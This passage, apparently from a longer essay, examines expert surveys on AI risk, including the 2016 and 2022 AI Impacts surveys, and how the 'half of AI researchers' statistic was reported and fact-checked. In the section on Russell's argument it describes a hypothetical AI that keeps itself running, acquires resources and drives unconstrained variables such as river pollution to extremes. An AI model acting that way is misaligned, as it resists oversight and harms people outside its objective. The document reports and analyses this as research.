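Etzioni's question concerns only the first factor. For the 20 Fellows who answered "never", that factor is close to zero, so they would see little threat from superintelligence. The other 60 expected it to arrive, and their answers are compatible with any value of the second factor. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 60 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have seemed to support Etzioni's headline, while one who expected it in 15 years and thought it harmless would have seemed to be an exception. At most, the poll shows that a quarter of the respondents saw no threat from superintelligence.

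The poll is also weaker evidence about dates than it looks. Respondents could give only one answer, so a Fellow who thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence before 2041 would still have picked "more than 25 years". Many people would consider a 30% chance within 25 years a good reason to start preparing. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", which would have exaggerated the answers about as much in the other direction.

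Etzioni does have a point. In ordinary speech, a threat is usually something fairly close. A distant technology also leaves more time to make it safe, and safety research today may be wasted if nobody knows what the machines will look like. Someone who accepts this can reasonably think AI researchers should work on other things for now, even if superintelligence would be dangerous. But this is an argument about priorities, and a poll could support it only if the questions were about priorities.

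A question about when superintelligence will arrive could still be a fair stand-in for one about its danger if everyone who expected it late also thought it safe. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex in June 2017 that past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and rating its risks highly. He was reviewing a new survey that had asked about both.

### Inviting everyone who had published

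Dafoe had run that survey with Grace, John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and it had already closed when he answered Etzioni. They released the results as a preprint in May 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in 2018.

They wrote to every researcher who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

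Müller and Bostrom had found most of their respondents at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, so their sample favored people who were already interested in the poll's subject. In 2016, Grace's team invited researchers with papers at NIPS or ICML. Reviewers accept those papers for their technical work, most of which has no connection with the long-run fate of humanity. An interest in superintelligence therefore had little influence on who was invited, though it could still influence who accepted. To limit this, the team left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation email, promised confidentiality, offered payment and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes. The survey's opening page was also more neutral than Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors. The page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, describes a study of "progress in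 artificial intelligence" and does not mention danger.

With a complete list of authors, other researchers can also apply the same rule in a later year and compare the results, as the 2022 survey did, and the pollsters can look up people who didn't respond. Grace's team gathered public information on a random sample of 399 nonrespondents and found that they had somewhat longer careers and more citations than the respondents, though this can't show what they think about AI.

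The list also had limits. One paper was enough for an invitation, and the median respondent had a career of only six years, whereas a Fellow of AAAI has usually contributed to the field for at least ten. A reader who wants the views of the most eminent researchers could reasonably prefer Etzioni's group, but the conference authors are clearly a better source for the opinion of ordinary practitioners.

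The two conferences also represent only machine learning, not the whole of AI. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked a broader group nearly the same question about HLMI. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2057 among their respondents, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. These similar medians suggest that surveying only machine learning researchers had little effect on the dates, but Grace and colleagues acknowledged that the groups might still differ on other topics, which include danger.

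The survey had close ties to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Grace, Dafoe and Evans all listed it as an affiliation, and it helped fund the work, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, which also funded research on AI risk. The team thanked Bostrom "for inspiring this work". Readers might suspect that people already worried about AI had run another poll to show that others were worried too. These ties could have affected which questions the team asked and how it presented the answers, but they are unlikely to have affected whom it invited, because the invitation list came from the conferences.

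### One chance in twenty

The survey's most direct question about danger was the Oxford poll's five-outcome question, with the labels changed at both ends of the scale. Grace's team added "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of "extremely good", and changed Müller and Bostrom's "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The new label avoids Bostrom's technical term, which many machine learning researchers had probably never seen. But "e.g." makes extinction only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent who was thinking of a permanent worldwide dictatorship could also have assigned probability to that category.

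Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers varies. Grace reported that 355 people answered the five-outcome question, three more than the paper's total of 352 respondents. The comparison with non-respondents covers 406 respondents, perhaps because it includes people who did not finish. These differences are too small to affect the result much.

The table compares the 2016 answers with those of the most-cited authors in the Oxford poll. The two columns use different statistics, because the Oxford paper has only means for this question and the 2016 paper only medians.

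| Outcome | Most-cited authors, 2013 (mean) | Conference authors, 2016 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 40% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 5% |

The medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. Alexander's review lists the neutral outcome at 40% instead of the paper's 20%, which brings his total to 100%.

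Alexander thought the new results looked "pretty much the same" as those of the most-cited authors. That is plausible, but a table that compares means with medians can't confirm it, because a single group's mean and median can differ considerably. In the 2023 survey, for example, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a median of 5% for "extremely bad" and a mean of 9% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

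The 2016 result describes the middle of the group, which the Oxford poll did not. At least half of the people who answered gave a 5% or higher chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. They answered before reading any argument that AI might be dangerous, which came near the end of the questionnaire, although some had just answered questions about whether AI might speed up its own development. The 5% is also hard to attribute to a belief that HLMI was near. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent who had to name a year for an even chance of HLMI put it 40 years away, beyond Etzioni's 25-year horizon.

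It is less certain whether people mean much by 5%. It is a round number near the bottom of the scale, and someone who thinks "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may write 5% without having considered 1% or 0.1%. Grace thought it notable when scientists give a project they know well a 5% chance of an outcome near human extinction, but added that the result "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". A 2019 follow-up led by Zhang found a median of 2%.

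### What researchers made of Russell's argument

Some participants also read and judged a short version of an argument by Russell. His concern is that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. He gives two reasons this could be a problem. The goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define. And a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

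Russell adds that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a machine that runs a factory might control output, electricity use and the waste that goes into a river, with an objective that includes only output, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. If dumping more waste allows even slightly more output, the machine will dump as much as it can, without any intent to harm the river. Russell compares this to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

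Grace's team asked three questions about this argument, and in a separate part of the survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The table shows the share of respondents who chose each answer. The answers run from least to most favourable to Russell's concern in the first two rows, and from lowest to highest in the others.

| Question | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
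|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | Equally: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | Equally hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |
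| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less: 5% | Less: 6% | About the same: 41% | More: 35% | Much more: 12% |

Seventy per cent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only outsiders worry about such problems. The question's design probably raised that figure a little, because respondents read a brief case by a famous colleague, with no reply from a critic, and three of the five possible answers began with "yes".

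However, 63% considered working on the problem today less valuable than other work in AI. In a summary, Grace describes "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments about AI safety. That is fair for the premises, but if the conclusion is that more AI researchers should switch to working on the problem now, most respondents rejected it.

The survey had no question about their reasons. They may have thought that the danger was too distant, as Etzioni did, that other people would take care of it, or that nobody could make progress until the machines were better understood. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the answer, since only a third thought the problem was harder than other problems in the field.

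Alexander found the pattern puzzling and tried to estimate how many researchers held all the beliefs that ought to make them worry. About 50% gave at least a 10% chance to HLMI within ten years. By his reckoning, about 40% thought it more likely than not that AI would soon speed up technological progress enormously once it did most research. And 70% thought Russell had a point. Multiplying the three gives

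0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14

or 14% of researchers, yet only 5% had called the problem one of the most important in the field. The calculation assumes that the three beliefs are independent, and Alexander admitted that he lacked the individual answers to check. If the same people tended to hold all three, the share would be higher than 14%. The last step is also generous, because the 70% includes everyone who called the problem only moderately important. He suspected that some researchers accepted the arguments without acting on them, as people do who agree that they should give more to charity.

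Grace and colleagues reported that 48% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, while 12% wanted less. These answers don't necessarily show concern about extinction, because the definition covered any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Its examples ranged from "long-term existential risks" to making algorithms easier for people to interpret, so a researcher worried only about unreliable medical software could have answered "more". The sample was also much smaller than for the five-outcome question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later gave it as 167 people, which means about 80 wanted more safety research.

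Another part of the questionnaire shows that some researchers were unimpressed by public fears. It asked how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 74 people who described one, 13 said that the public underestimates how far away general AI is. Eleven named the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. Only two said that people overestimate how far away powerful AI is. These 74 chose to write about misunderstandings, so they may have been more dismissive than the other respondents, but their comments resemble those that Etzioni printed.

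### How the 5% figure became known

The paper's abstract, which is the same in the journal version, is entirely about dates. It gives years for translating languages, driving a truck, writing a bestseller and performing surgery, then forecasts for all tasks and all jobs. The 5% appears in the body, in the third of four numbered findings, under a heading that begins by describing HLMI as "likely to have positive outcomes". This placement suggests that the team's main aim was not to spread alarm.

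Grace highlighted the figure in her summary of the survey on the AI Impacts blog on 8 June 2017. She wrote that, according to the median researcher, AI has a "one in twenty chance of being extremely bad on net". Her wording omits the condition that HLMI exists, which makes little difference for respondents who were sure that it would exist one day. In a long post the same day, Alexander discussed the five outcomes and the answers on Russell's argument. He concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was "now just empirically wrong". At the end of the post, he disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.

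Newspapers and magazines mostly covered the dates, but many also mentioned the 5%. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs and notes that they usually described the figure as low. The *Daily Mail* and the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* treated it as relatively good news, and *New Scientist* found it less alarming than the prospect of major social change. Journalists could reassure their readers without misreporting the survey, since the median probabilities for the two good outcomes were 20% and 25%.

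Three years later, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same number to argue the opposite in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future. He was replying to Etzioni, who had described the case for existential risk from AI as "very much a fringe argument". Ord agreed that this would be a good reason for scepticism if it were true, but he cited the 2016 survey and prominent researchers who had warned of the danger, including Russell. He reported that 70% saw some merit in Russell's argument, 48% wanted more safety research, and half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. He found the last result the most remarkable and asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would say such a thing about the field's ultimate goal.

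Ord read the median correctly, whereas many reviewers of the Oxford poll had misread their figures. But he described the respondents as "top researchers", which is generous because anyone with one paper at either conference could be included. His rhetorical question is hard to answer without similar polls of other experts, such as virologists or nuclear engineers.

Ord also thought the two camps were closer than they seemed. He wrote that both expected human-level AI to be decades away, and that those who urged caution were mostly asking for research, not regulation. They still disagreed about whether a possible catastrophe several decades away should concern anyone now. The 2016 survey question closest to that dispute was about the value of working on Russell's problem today, and the majority answer was nearer to Etzioni's view than to Ord's.

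## The 2022 survey of machine learning authors

In 2022, AI Impacts asked a new group of machine learning researchers the 2016 questions. Katja Grace ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun, and Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier worked on the analysis. They accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August, before ChatGPT's release that November.

AI Impacts ran the new survey from Berkeley, whereas several of the 2016 survey's authors had belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Grace and Salvatier worked on both surveys. Grace recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she also tried out invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

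### Why the questions stayed the same

Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the survey was "as similar to the 2016 one as practical". If pollsters change their wording, they can't tell a change of opinion from a framing effect. The 2019 follow-up, which found a median of 2% for "extremely bad", had this problem because Baobao Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable with the data from 2016 or 2022.

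Because the survey kept the old wording, its five-outcome question still gave human extinction as only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Grace added a new question to address this problem.

The team started with everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. They left a random half of these authors to another research team's survey and emailed everyone in the other half whose address they could find. Of the about 4,271 people they contacted, 738 (17%) responded. The response rate in 2016 was 21%, but from a much shorter list.

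The invitations described the topic in broad terms and did not mention risk. Most offered payment, which reached $50 in the final round. The opening page of the questionnaire, which AI Impacts also published, describes a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" that takes about 15 minutes.

### The five outcomes in 2016 and 2022

Grace and colleagues later counted 559 answers to the five-outcome question, which again assumed that HLMI would exist. The table compares these answers with those from 2016.

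| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The means, which the 2016 paper left out, support Scott Alexander's impression that the conference authors surveyed in 2016 thought much like the most-cited authors in the Oxford poll. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in one group and 8% in the other, and the groups' means for "on balance bad" and "more or less neutral" also differed by one percentage point each.

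Between 2016 and 2022, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% while the mean rose by half. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%, but its mean fell only a little, by less than the mean for "extremely bad" rose. The medians therefore suggest that researchers became less hopeful but no more afraid, whereas the means suggest mainly an increase in fear.

Both descriptions are correct. Medians tend to stay at round numbers and then jump, so a halving from 20% to 10% can look larger than the underlying change in answers. Means can shift because a minority of answers changed, as happened here.

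### How the answers were spread

Grace charted each respondent's answer in AI Impacts' blog post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (8 March 2023). Each column uses five colours to show one respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes, and she sorted the columns by the probability of the worst outcome. To her, the most notable change was the "big black bar of doom" at one end of the chart. It represents the respondents who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%, and their share had grown from 3% in 2016 to 9%.

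Together with two figures from the results page, this gives a rough picture of the 2022 answers for "extremely bad":

- 25% of respondents gave it 0%.
- 27% gave it more than 0% but less than 10%.
- 39% gave it at least 10% but less than 50%.
- 9% gave it 50% or more.

Few of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability near the median of 5%. A quarter put it at zero, though some of them may have been rounding down. The other three quarters gave it about 19% on average.

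The median would also have doubled to 10% if about a dozen of the 559 respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, since 52% gave less than 10%. Few people can have a firm reason to choose one of these numbers over the other, so the matching medians of 5% in both years are weaker evidence of stable opinion than they seem.

Much of the rise in the mean came from growth in the most pessimistic group. If everyone in that group had answered 50% in both years, its growth from 3% to 9% of respondents would have accounted for three of the five points by which the mean rose. The group grew from about 11 people in 2016 to roughly 50 in 2022, which is too large an increase to plausibly be due to chance in sampling. But the 2022 respondents were mostly different people in a much larger field, so the increase isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The rise in the mean may not be a lasting trend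 either, because the mean was back at 9% in the 2023 survey.

Asking the same people twice would be a better test. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave those who replied the same questions they had answered before, but its results page does not include this group's answers.

Grace added the means for the two bad outcomes, 17% and 14%, and wrote that researchers put 31% of their credence on AI "making the world markedly worse". "Markedly" is her word, and it is strong for the outcome that the survey described only as "on balance bad". The total happens to match the "about one in three" of the Oxford poll, though existential catastrophe made up more of the Oxford figure. The means for the two good outcomes added up to 50%.

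She also warned against reading the result to mean that only about 5% of researchers expected an extremely bad outcome, a mistake that had been common with the Oxford poll. That, she wrote, would be "much less alarming" than a median estimate of 5%.

### More support for safety research

Opinions on how much priority AI safety research should get changed more between 2016 and 2022 than the median estimate of the danger did. In 2022, 69% of the 263 people who answered the question wanted society to give this research more priority, up from 49% of 167 in 2016. The share who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%.

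Respondents also took Stuart Russell's argument about misdirected goals more seriously than in 2016. The share who called the problem very important, or one of the most important in the field, rose from 39% to 58%. The share who considered work on it less valuable at present than other work in AI fell from 63% to 40%, and the share who considered it more valuable rose from 8% to 27%. Etzioni's position on priorities still had more support than the opposing one, but it no longer had a majority.

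The combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2059, compared with 2061 in the earlier survey, so a belief that HLMI was coming much sooner can hardly explain researchers' greater concern. AI Impacts described the forecast as "about eight years shorter". That is true of the wait, which fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

### The new extinction question

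When Grace looked back at the five-outcome question, she thought it ambiguous how bad "extremely bad" was. She therefore wrote an extinction question in two versions:

- The general version asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.
- The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

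No respondent saw both versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the general version (149 answers) and 10% for the loss-of-control version (162 answers). Grace and colleagues later published the means, which were 15.7% and 20.5%.

These results are in the wrong order. Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the general version can't be less probable than the loss-of-control version. Grace called the result weird in her announcement, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted as *2022 AI expert survey results*. She suggested that it might have arisen by chance from who got which version, since the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

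AI Impacts suggests a second possible explanation on its results page, the representativeness heuristic. People tend to judge a specific story more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture, and "we lose control of the machines" is more specific than "AI advances". The 2022 data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even if the two wordings had no effect, chance would produce a difference between the means at least this large about one time in twelve. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians from much larger groups, which makes it less likely that the difference was due to chance.

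Grace was more interested in how high both medians were. If respondents to the five-outcome question had mostly been thinking of lesser disasters, the probabilities should have been lower when the question was specifically about extinction or something equally permanent. They weren't, so she guessed that much of the probability on "extremely bad" referred to disasters on that scale. This inference is reasonable, but the people who answered the extinction question had also received the five-outcome question, and some may have repeated their earlier number instead of thinking again.

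### Why so few people answered each version

Of the 738 people who took the survey, 149 answered the general version. Most of the other 589 never saw it, because AI Impacts had far more questions than anyone could answer in 15 minutes and the survey software gave each person a random selection.

All respondents were asked the five-outcome question, but fewer than 738 answered it, probably because 27% of respondents did not finish the survey. Most of the other questions went to smaller groups. For example, 386 people judged an argument that AI research by machines could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and 202 gave usable dates for the full automation of labour. The two versions of the extinction question together received 311 answers.

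The software assigned the extinction question at random, so the 149 should resemble the other respondents, apart from chance differences. If respondents had chosen their own questions, those who worried about extinction would probably have picked that one, and its median would have reflected their views. Random assignment can't correct for differences between the people who took the survey and those who ignored the invitation.

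Its cost is precision. The usual measure of how far an average may be off through chance is the standard error, the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of their number. For the general version this gives

22.1 / √149 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The true mean among all respondents would then probably be within about twice that distance of 15.7%, or between 12% and 19%. If all 738 had answered, with the same spread, the range would have been roughly 14% to 17%. The 149 answers are therefore enough to show that respondents on average put the probability well above 1%, but too few to distinguish a mean of 14% from one of 17%.

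### One survey, six headlines

Anyone who wanted to summarise the survey in a sentence could choose among at least six accurate figures:

| Figure | What it describes | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect, if HLMI exists | Five-outcome question | 559 |
| 14% | Mean probability of the same | Five-outcome question | 559 |
| 48% | Share of respondents who gave it at least 10% | Five-outcome question | 559 |
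| 25% | Share of respondents who gave it 0% | Five-outcome question | 559 |
| 5% | Median probability that AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | Extinction question, general version | 149 |
| 10% | Median probability that inability to control AI causes an extinction-level outcome | Extinction question, loss-of-control version | 162 |

The 48% and 25% figures are shares of respondents, and the other figures are probabilities. "A quarter of AI researchers see no chance of an extremely bad outcome" and "nearly half see at least a one-in-ten chance" both accurately describe the same 559 answers, but neither is about extinction alone.

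The extinction question is the better source for a claim about extinction, although it also covers permanent disempowerment and far fewer people answered it. The median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10%, so at least half of those 162 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. In 2023, a shorter statement about "half of AI researchers" reached a much larger audience than the survey itself.

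## How "half of AI researchers" became a public claim in 2023

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, and many people knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. According to a transcript, early in the talk they presented a statistic that had surprised Harris: "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. Harris repeated it, then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who made it thought there was a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

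The statistic came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median answer to the loss-of-control version of the extinction question was 10%. By the end of April 2023, versions of the claim had appeared in *The New York Times*, on NBC and in *TIME*.

### Four versions of the claim

On 24 March the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The first takeaway in the episode notes repeats the statistic almost word for word.

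On the same day, *The New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay began with the aeroplane, whose crash would now kill "you and everyone else on it". It then described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of those surveyed had given a 10% or greater chance of human extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems.

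Neither the talk nor the essay was mainly about extinction. Raskin told his audience that a self-improving AI that kills everyone was a real concern but "not what we're here to talk about". Most of the essay is about what machines that have mastered language might do to culture and democracy. "Disempowerment", which the essay mentions only in brackets, fits that argument better than extinction.

Harris and Raskin also appeared on NBC that month. Their interviewer, Lester Holt, reported that nearly half of the AI researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction". Raskin added the aeroplane comparison. Holt's figure matches the survey's five-outcome question, in which 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. The figure in the talk came from a different question.

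In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark asked *TIME*'s readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers gave AI the same chance. He later repeated the claim, this time about "half of all AI researchers". Both sentences link to AI Impacts' results page.

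The table compares these versions with the survey's wording. The last column shows how many respondents answered 10% or more on the survey question closest to each version.

| Version | Whose opinion | Cause | Outcome | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, loss-of-control version | 162 conference authors | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 50% |
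| "The AI Dilemma" talk | AI researchers | Inability to control AI | Extinction | 50% |
| *New York Times* essay | Over 700 top academics and company researchers | Future AI systems | Extinction, with disempowerment in brackets | Less than half |
| NBC interview | AI researchers in a survey | AI | An extremely bad outcome such as extinction | 48% |
| *TIME* article | AI researchers, then all AI researchers | AI | Extinction | Less than half |

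The claim also spread without the 10% figure. BroBible's headline was *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, though the article quotes Harris in full. Taken literally, the headline probably understates the survey's result, because three quarters of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability above 0%.

### What changed between the survey and the claim

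The talk and *TIME* presented the survey respondents' views as those of AI researchers in general. Pollsters routinely generalize from a sample, such as from a thousand people to all Americans, but this is safe only if the people who answer resemble the rest. AI Impacts had invited authors from two machine learning conferences, and 83% of them did not reply. Adding "who answered a survey" after "AI researchers" would have warned readers that the figure described only those who replied.

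The *Times* essay also made the respondents sound more eminent and closer to the industry. One paper at either conference was enough for an invitation, even if its author was a student or had never worked for a company. Some respondents do fit the essay's description, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, whom AI Impacts thanked for taking part. The aeroplane comparison depends on that description, because readers would be less alarmed to hear that half of the people who had recently published on aeronautics were worried about some future aircraft.

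The talk and Tegmark's article left out disempowerment, and the essay left it out of its comparison with a plane crash. A plane crash kills everyone on board, but a respondent could have given 10% because they thought people might survive under the permanent control of machines, which would be a different catastrophe. We can't tell from the survey how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment.

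The talk kept the phrase about inability to control AI, so it matched the version of the question with a median of 10%. The essay and Tegmark's article dropped the phrase and referred to AI in general. AI Impacts had also asked about AI in general, and the median of the 149 answers to that version was 5%. So on the question closest to what Tegmark wrote, half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance, and fewer than half can have given 10% or more.

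However, about 268 of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the higher figure was not just a result of one wording. Holt's version has the best support of the four because it came from the largest group of answers and, like the questionnaire, described extinction as an example of the outcome.

### The fact-checks

The journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about the statistic after a presentation. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, she told him it came from a survey that wasn't peer-reviewed and had one question and around 150 responses. Harris answered, "Don't trust one survey." Within weeks he had co-written the *Times* essay, which opened with the statistic. Swisher was about right on the number of responses to each version, but the survey had dozens of questions.

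After the essay and the video of the talk had spread, several writers checked the claim against the survey's data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people estimated the probability at 10% or higher. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, quoted this count in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and called the claim false. She wrote that it was "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of a profession of hundreds of thousands. She also objected that the extinction question gave no time frame, that "disempowerment of the human species" was vague, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey.

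In Sweden, Maria Gunther examined the claim for the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* and Mathias Sundin for the website Warp News. Sundin's article, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (9 May 2023), treats the claim as a factoid, which he defines as "an invented or assumed statement presented as a fact". Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, recommended the article the next day.

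Weiss-Blatt asked *The New York Times* and *TIME* for corrections. Tegmark's two sentences were still in the online version of his article after *TIME* updated the page in August 2026.

AI Impacts responds to the complaint about peer review by arguing that reviewers had in effect already approved the method, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the near-identical 2016 survey. This is fair for the sampling and most of the questions, but it doesn't cover the extinction question, which was new in 2022 and produced the disputed figure.

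### Are 81 people enough?

Eighty-one is half of 162, so Mitchell's count agrees with the claim's "half". The doubt is whether so few people can represent the field.

The number alone is a weak objection. If 500 out of a thousand voters polled favoured some policy, nobody would dismiss the result because 500 people are a tiny part of the electorate. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, not the population's. Tegmark or anyone else who used the statistic could therefore reply that 162 people, picked at random from those who took the survey, are enough to show roughly what survey-takers thought.

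The answer depends on how rough an estimate one will accept. When a sample is evenly split, the standard error of the share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

It would be a mistake to present these 4 points as the margin of error. The true share lies within one standard error of the estimate only about two times in three. Pollsters usually report a margin wide enough to succeed 95 times in 100, which is about twice as large:

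1.96 × 3.9 ≈ 7.7 percentage points

The 162 answers are therefore compatible with a true share of 42% to 58%, so "roughly half" is a reasonable summary. A margin of 4 points would be correct for Holt's figure, because 559 people answered the five-outcome question.

Neither calculation accounts for non-response bias. The 83% who ignored the invitation may have been much less or much more worried than those who accepted it, so the true share among everyone invited could be far below 42% or far above 58%.

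Weiss-Blatt's point about the size of the profession is stronger when applied to who was eligible for the survey. Someone who worked on planning algorithms or robotics and published only outside the two conferences could not have been invited.

### The "4% response rate"

Some critics went further and treated the people who answered the extinction question as a fraction of everyone AI Impacts had contacted. For the loss-of-control version, this gives

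162 / 4,271 ≈ 4%

and for the general version, with 149 answers, about 3.5%. The Daily Beast reported that "only 3 percent" of the experts contacted for the survey had "answered the question at all". A reader would conclude that nearly everyone had seen the question and declined to answer it, perhaps because they thought it silly.

But the survey software had shown each version of the question to only a random selection of participants, so those who didn't see a version had not refused to answer it. Weiss-Blatt was harsher about the survey overall, but she correctly wrote that only a small percentage "were asked to respond" to the extinction question.

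A fairer response rate is the 162 answers divided by the number of invited people who would have been shown that version if everyone had taken part. Those who answered it made up 22% of the 738 participants, and 22% of the 4,271 people invited is about 940. The response rate for the question is then 162 out of 940, or 17%, the same as for the whole survey. This assumes that nobody quit before reaching the question, but 27% of participants did not finish. If all of them quit before the extinction question, the rate falls to about 13%. Both rates are low, but they are several times higher than 4%.

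AI Impacts published a long correction in October 2025, in which Grace explained that most questions went to only 5% to 50% of respondents. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. She conceded that the 2022 announcement had been terse and that this may have contributed to the misunderstanding. AI Impacts had stated on the results page from the start that participants received "randomized subsets" of the questions, but few people who saw the statistic in a newspaper would have read that passage.

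Her reassurance about people who dropped out applies less well to the 2022 survey, which the slogan came from. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few sceptics could have quit in protest. In 2022, only 73% finished. If everyone who quit did so before the extinction question and would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 50% to about 37%. That is the worst case, and most of them may have run out of time, but the possible error is larger than the margin of sampling error.

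The criticisms that don't rely on the 4% figure are stronger. Most of the invited authors did not reply, and the invitations covered only part of the field. The outcome in the question was broader than extinction, and the people who publicised the result chose the version with the higher median.

### The aeroplane comparison

In a Twitter thread the day after the *Times* essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called its opening "wildly misleading" (Giansiracusa, 2023). He argued that even a perfect survey would not have justified the comparison with an aeroplane. Engineers estimate the safety of a flight from well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the researchers' estimates of an AI apocalypse, he wrote, were "just made-up numbers". He agreed with much of the essay, though, and praised its demand for safety checks like those for new medicines.

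An engineer who gives a plane a 10% chance of crashing has presumably found something wrong with it, since planes almost never crash. Other engineers could check the finding by inspecting the same part. A machine learning researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction may only mean that nobody knows what very advanced AI would do and that extinction can't be ruled out. Other researchers can't inspect the system for a fault, because it doesn't exist yet. Tegmark's asteroid comparison has the same weakness, because astronomers would have calculated the asteroid's orbit.

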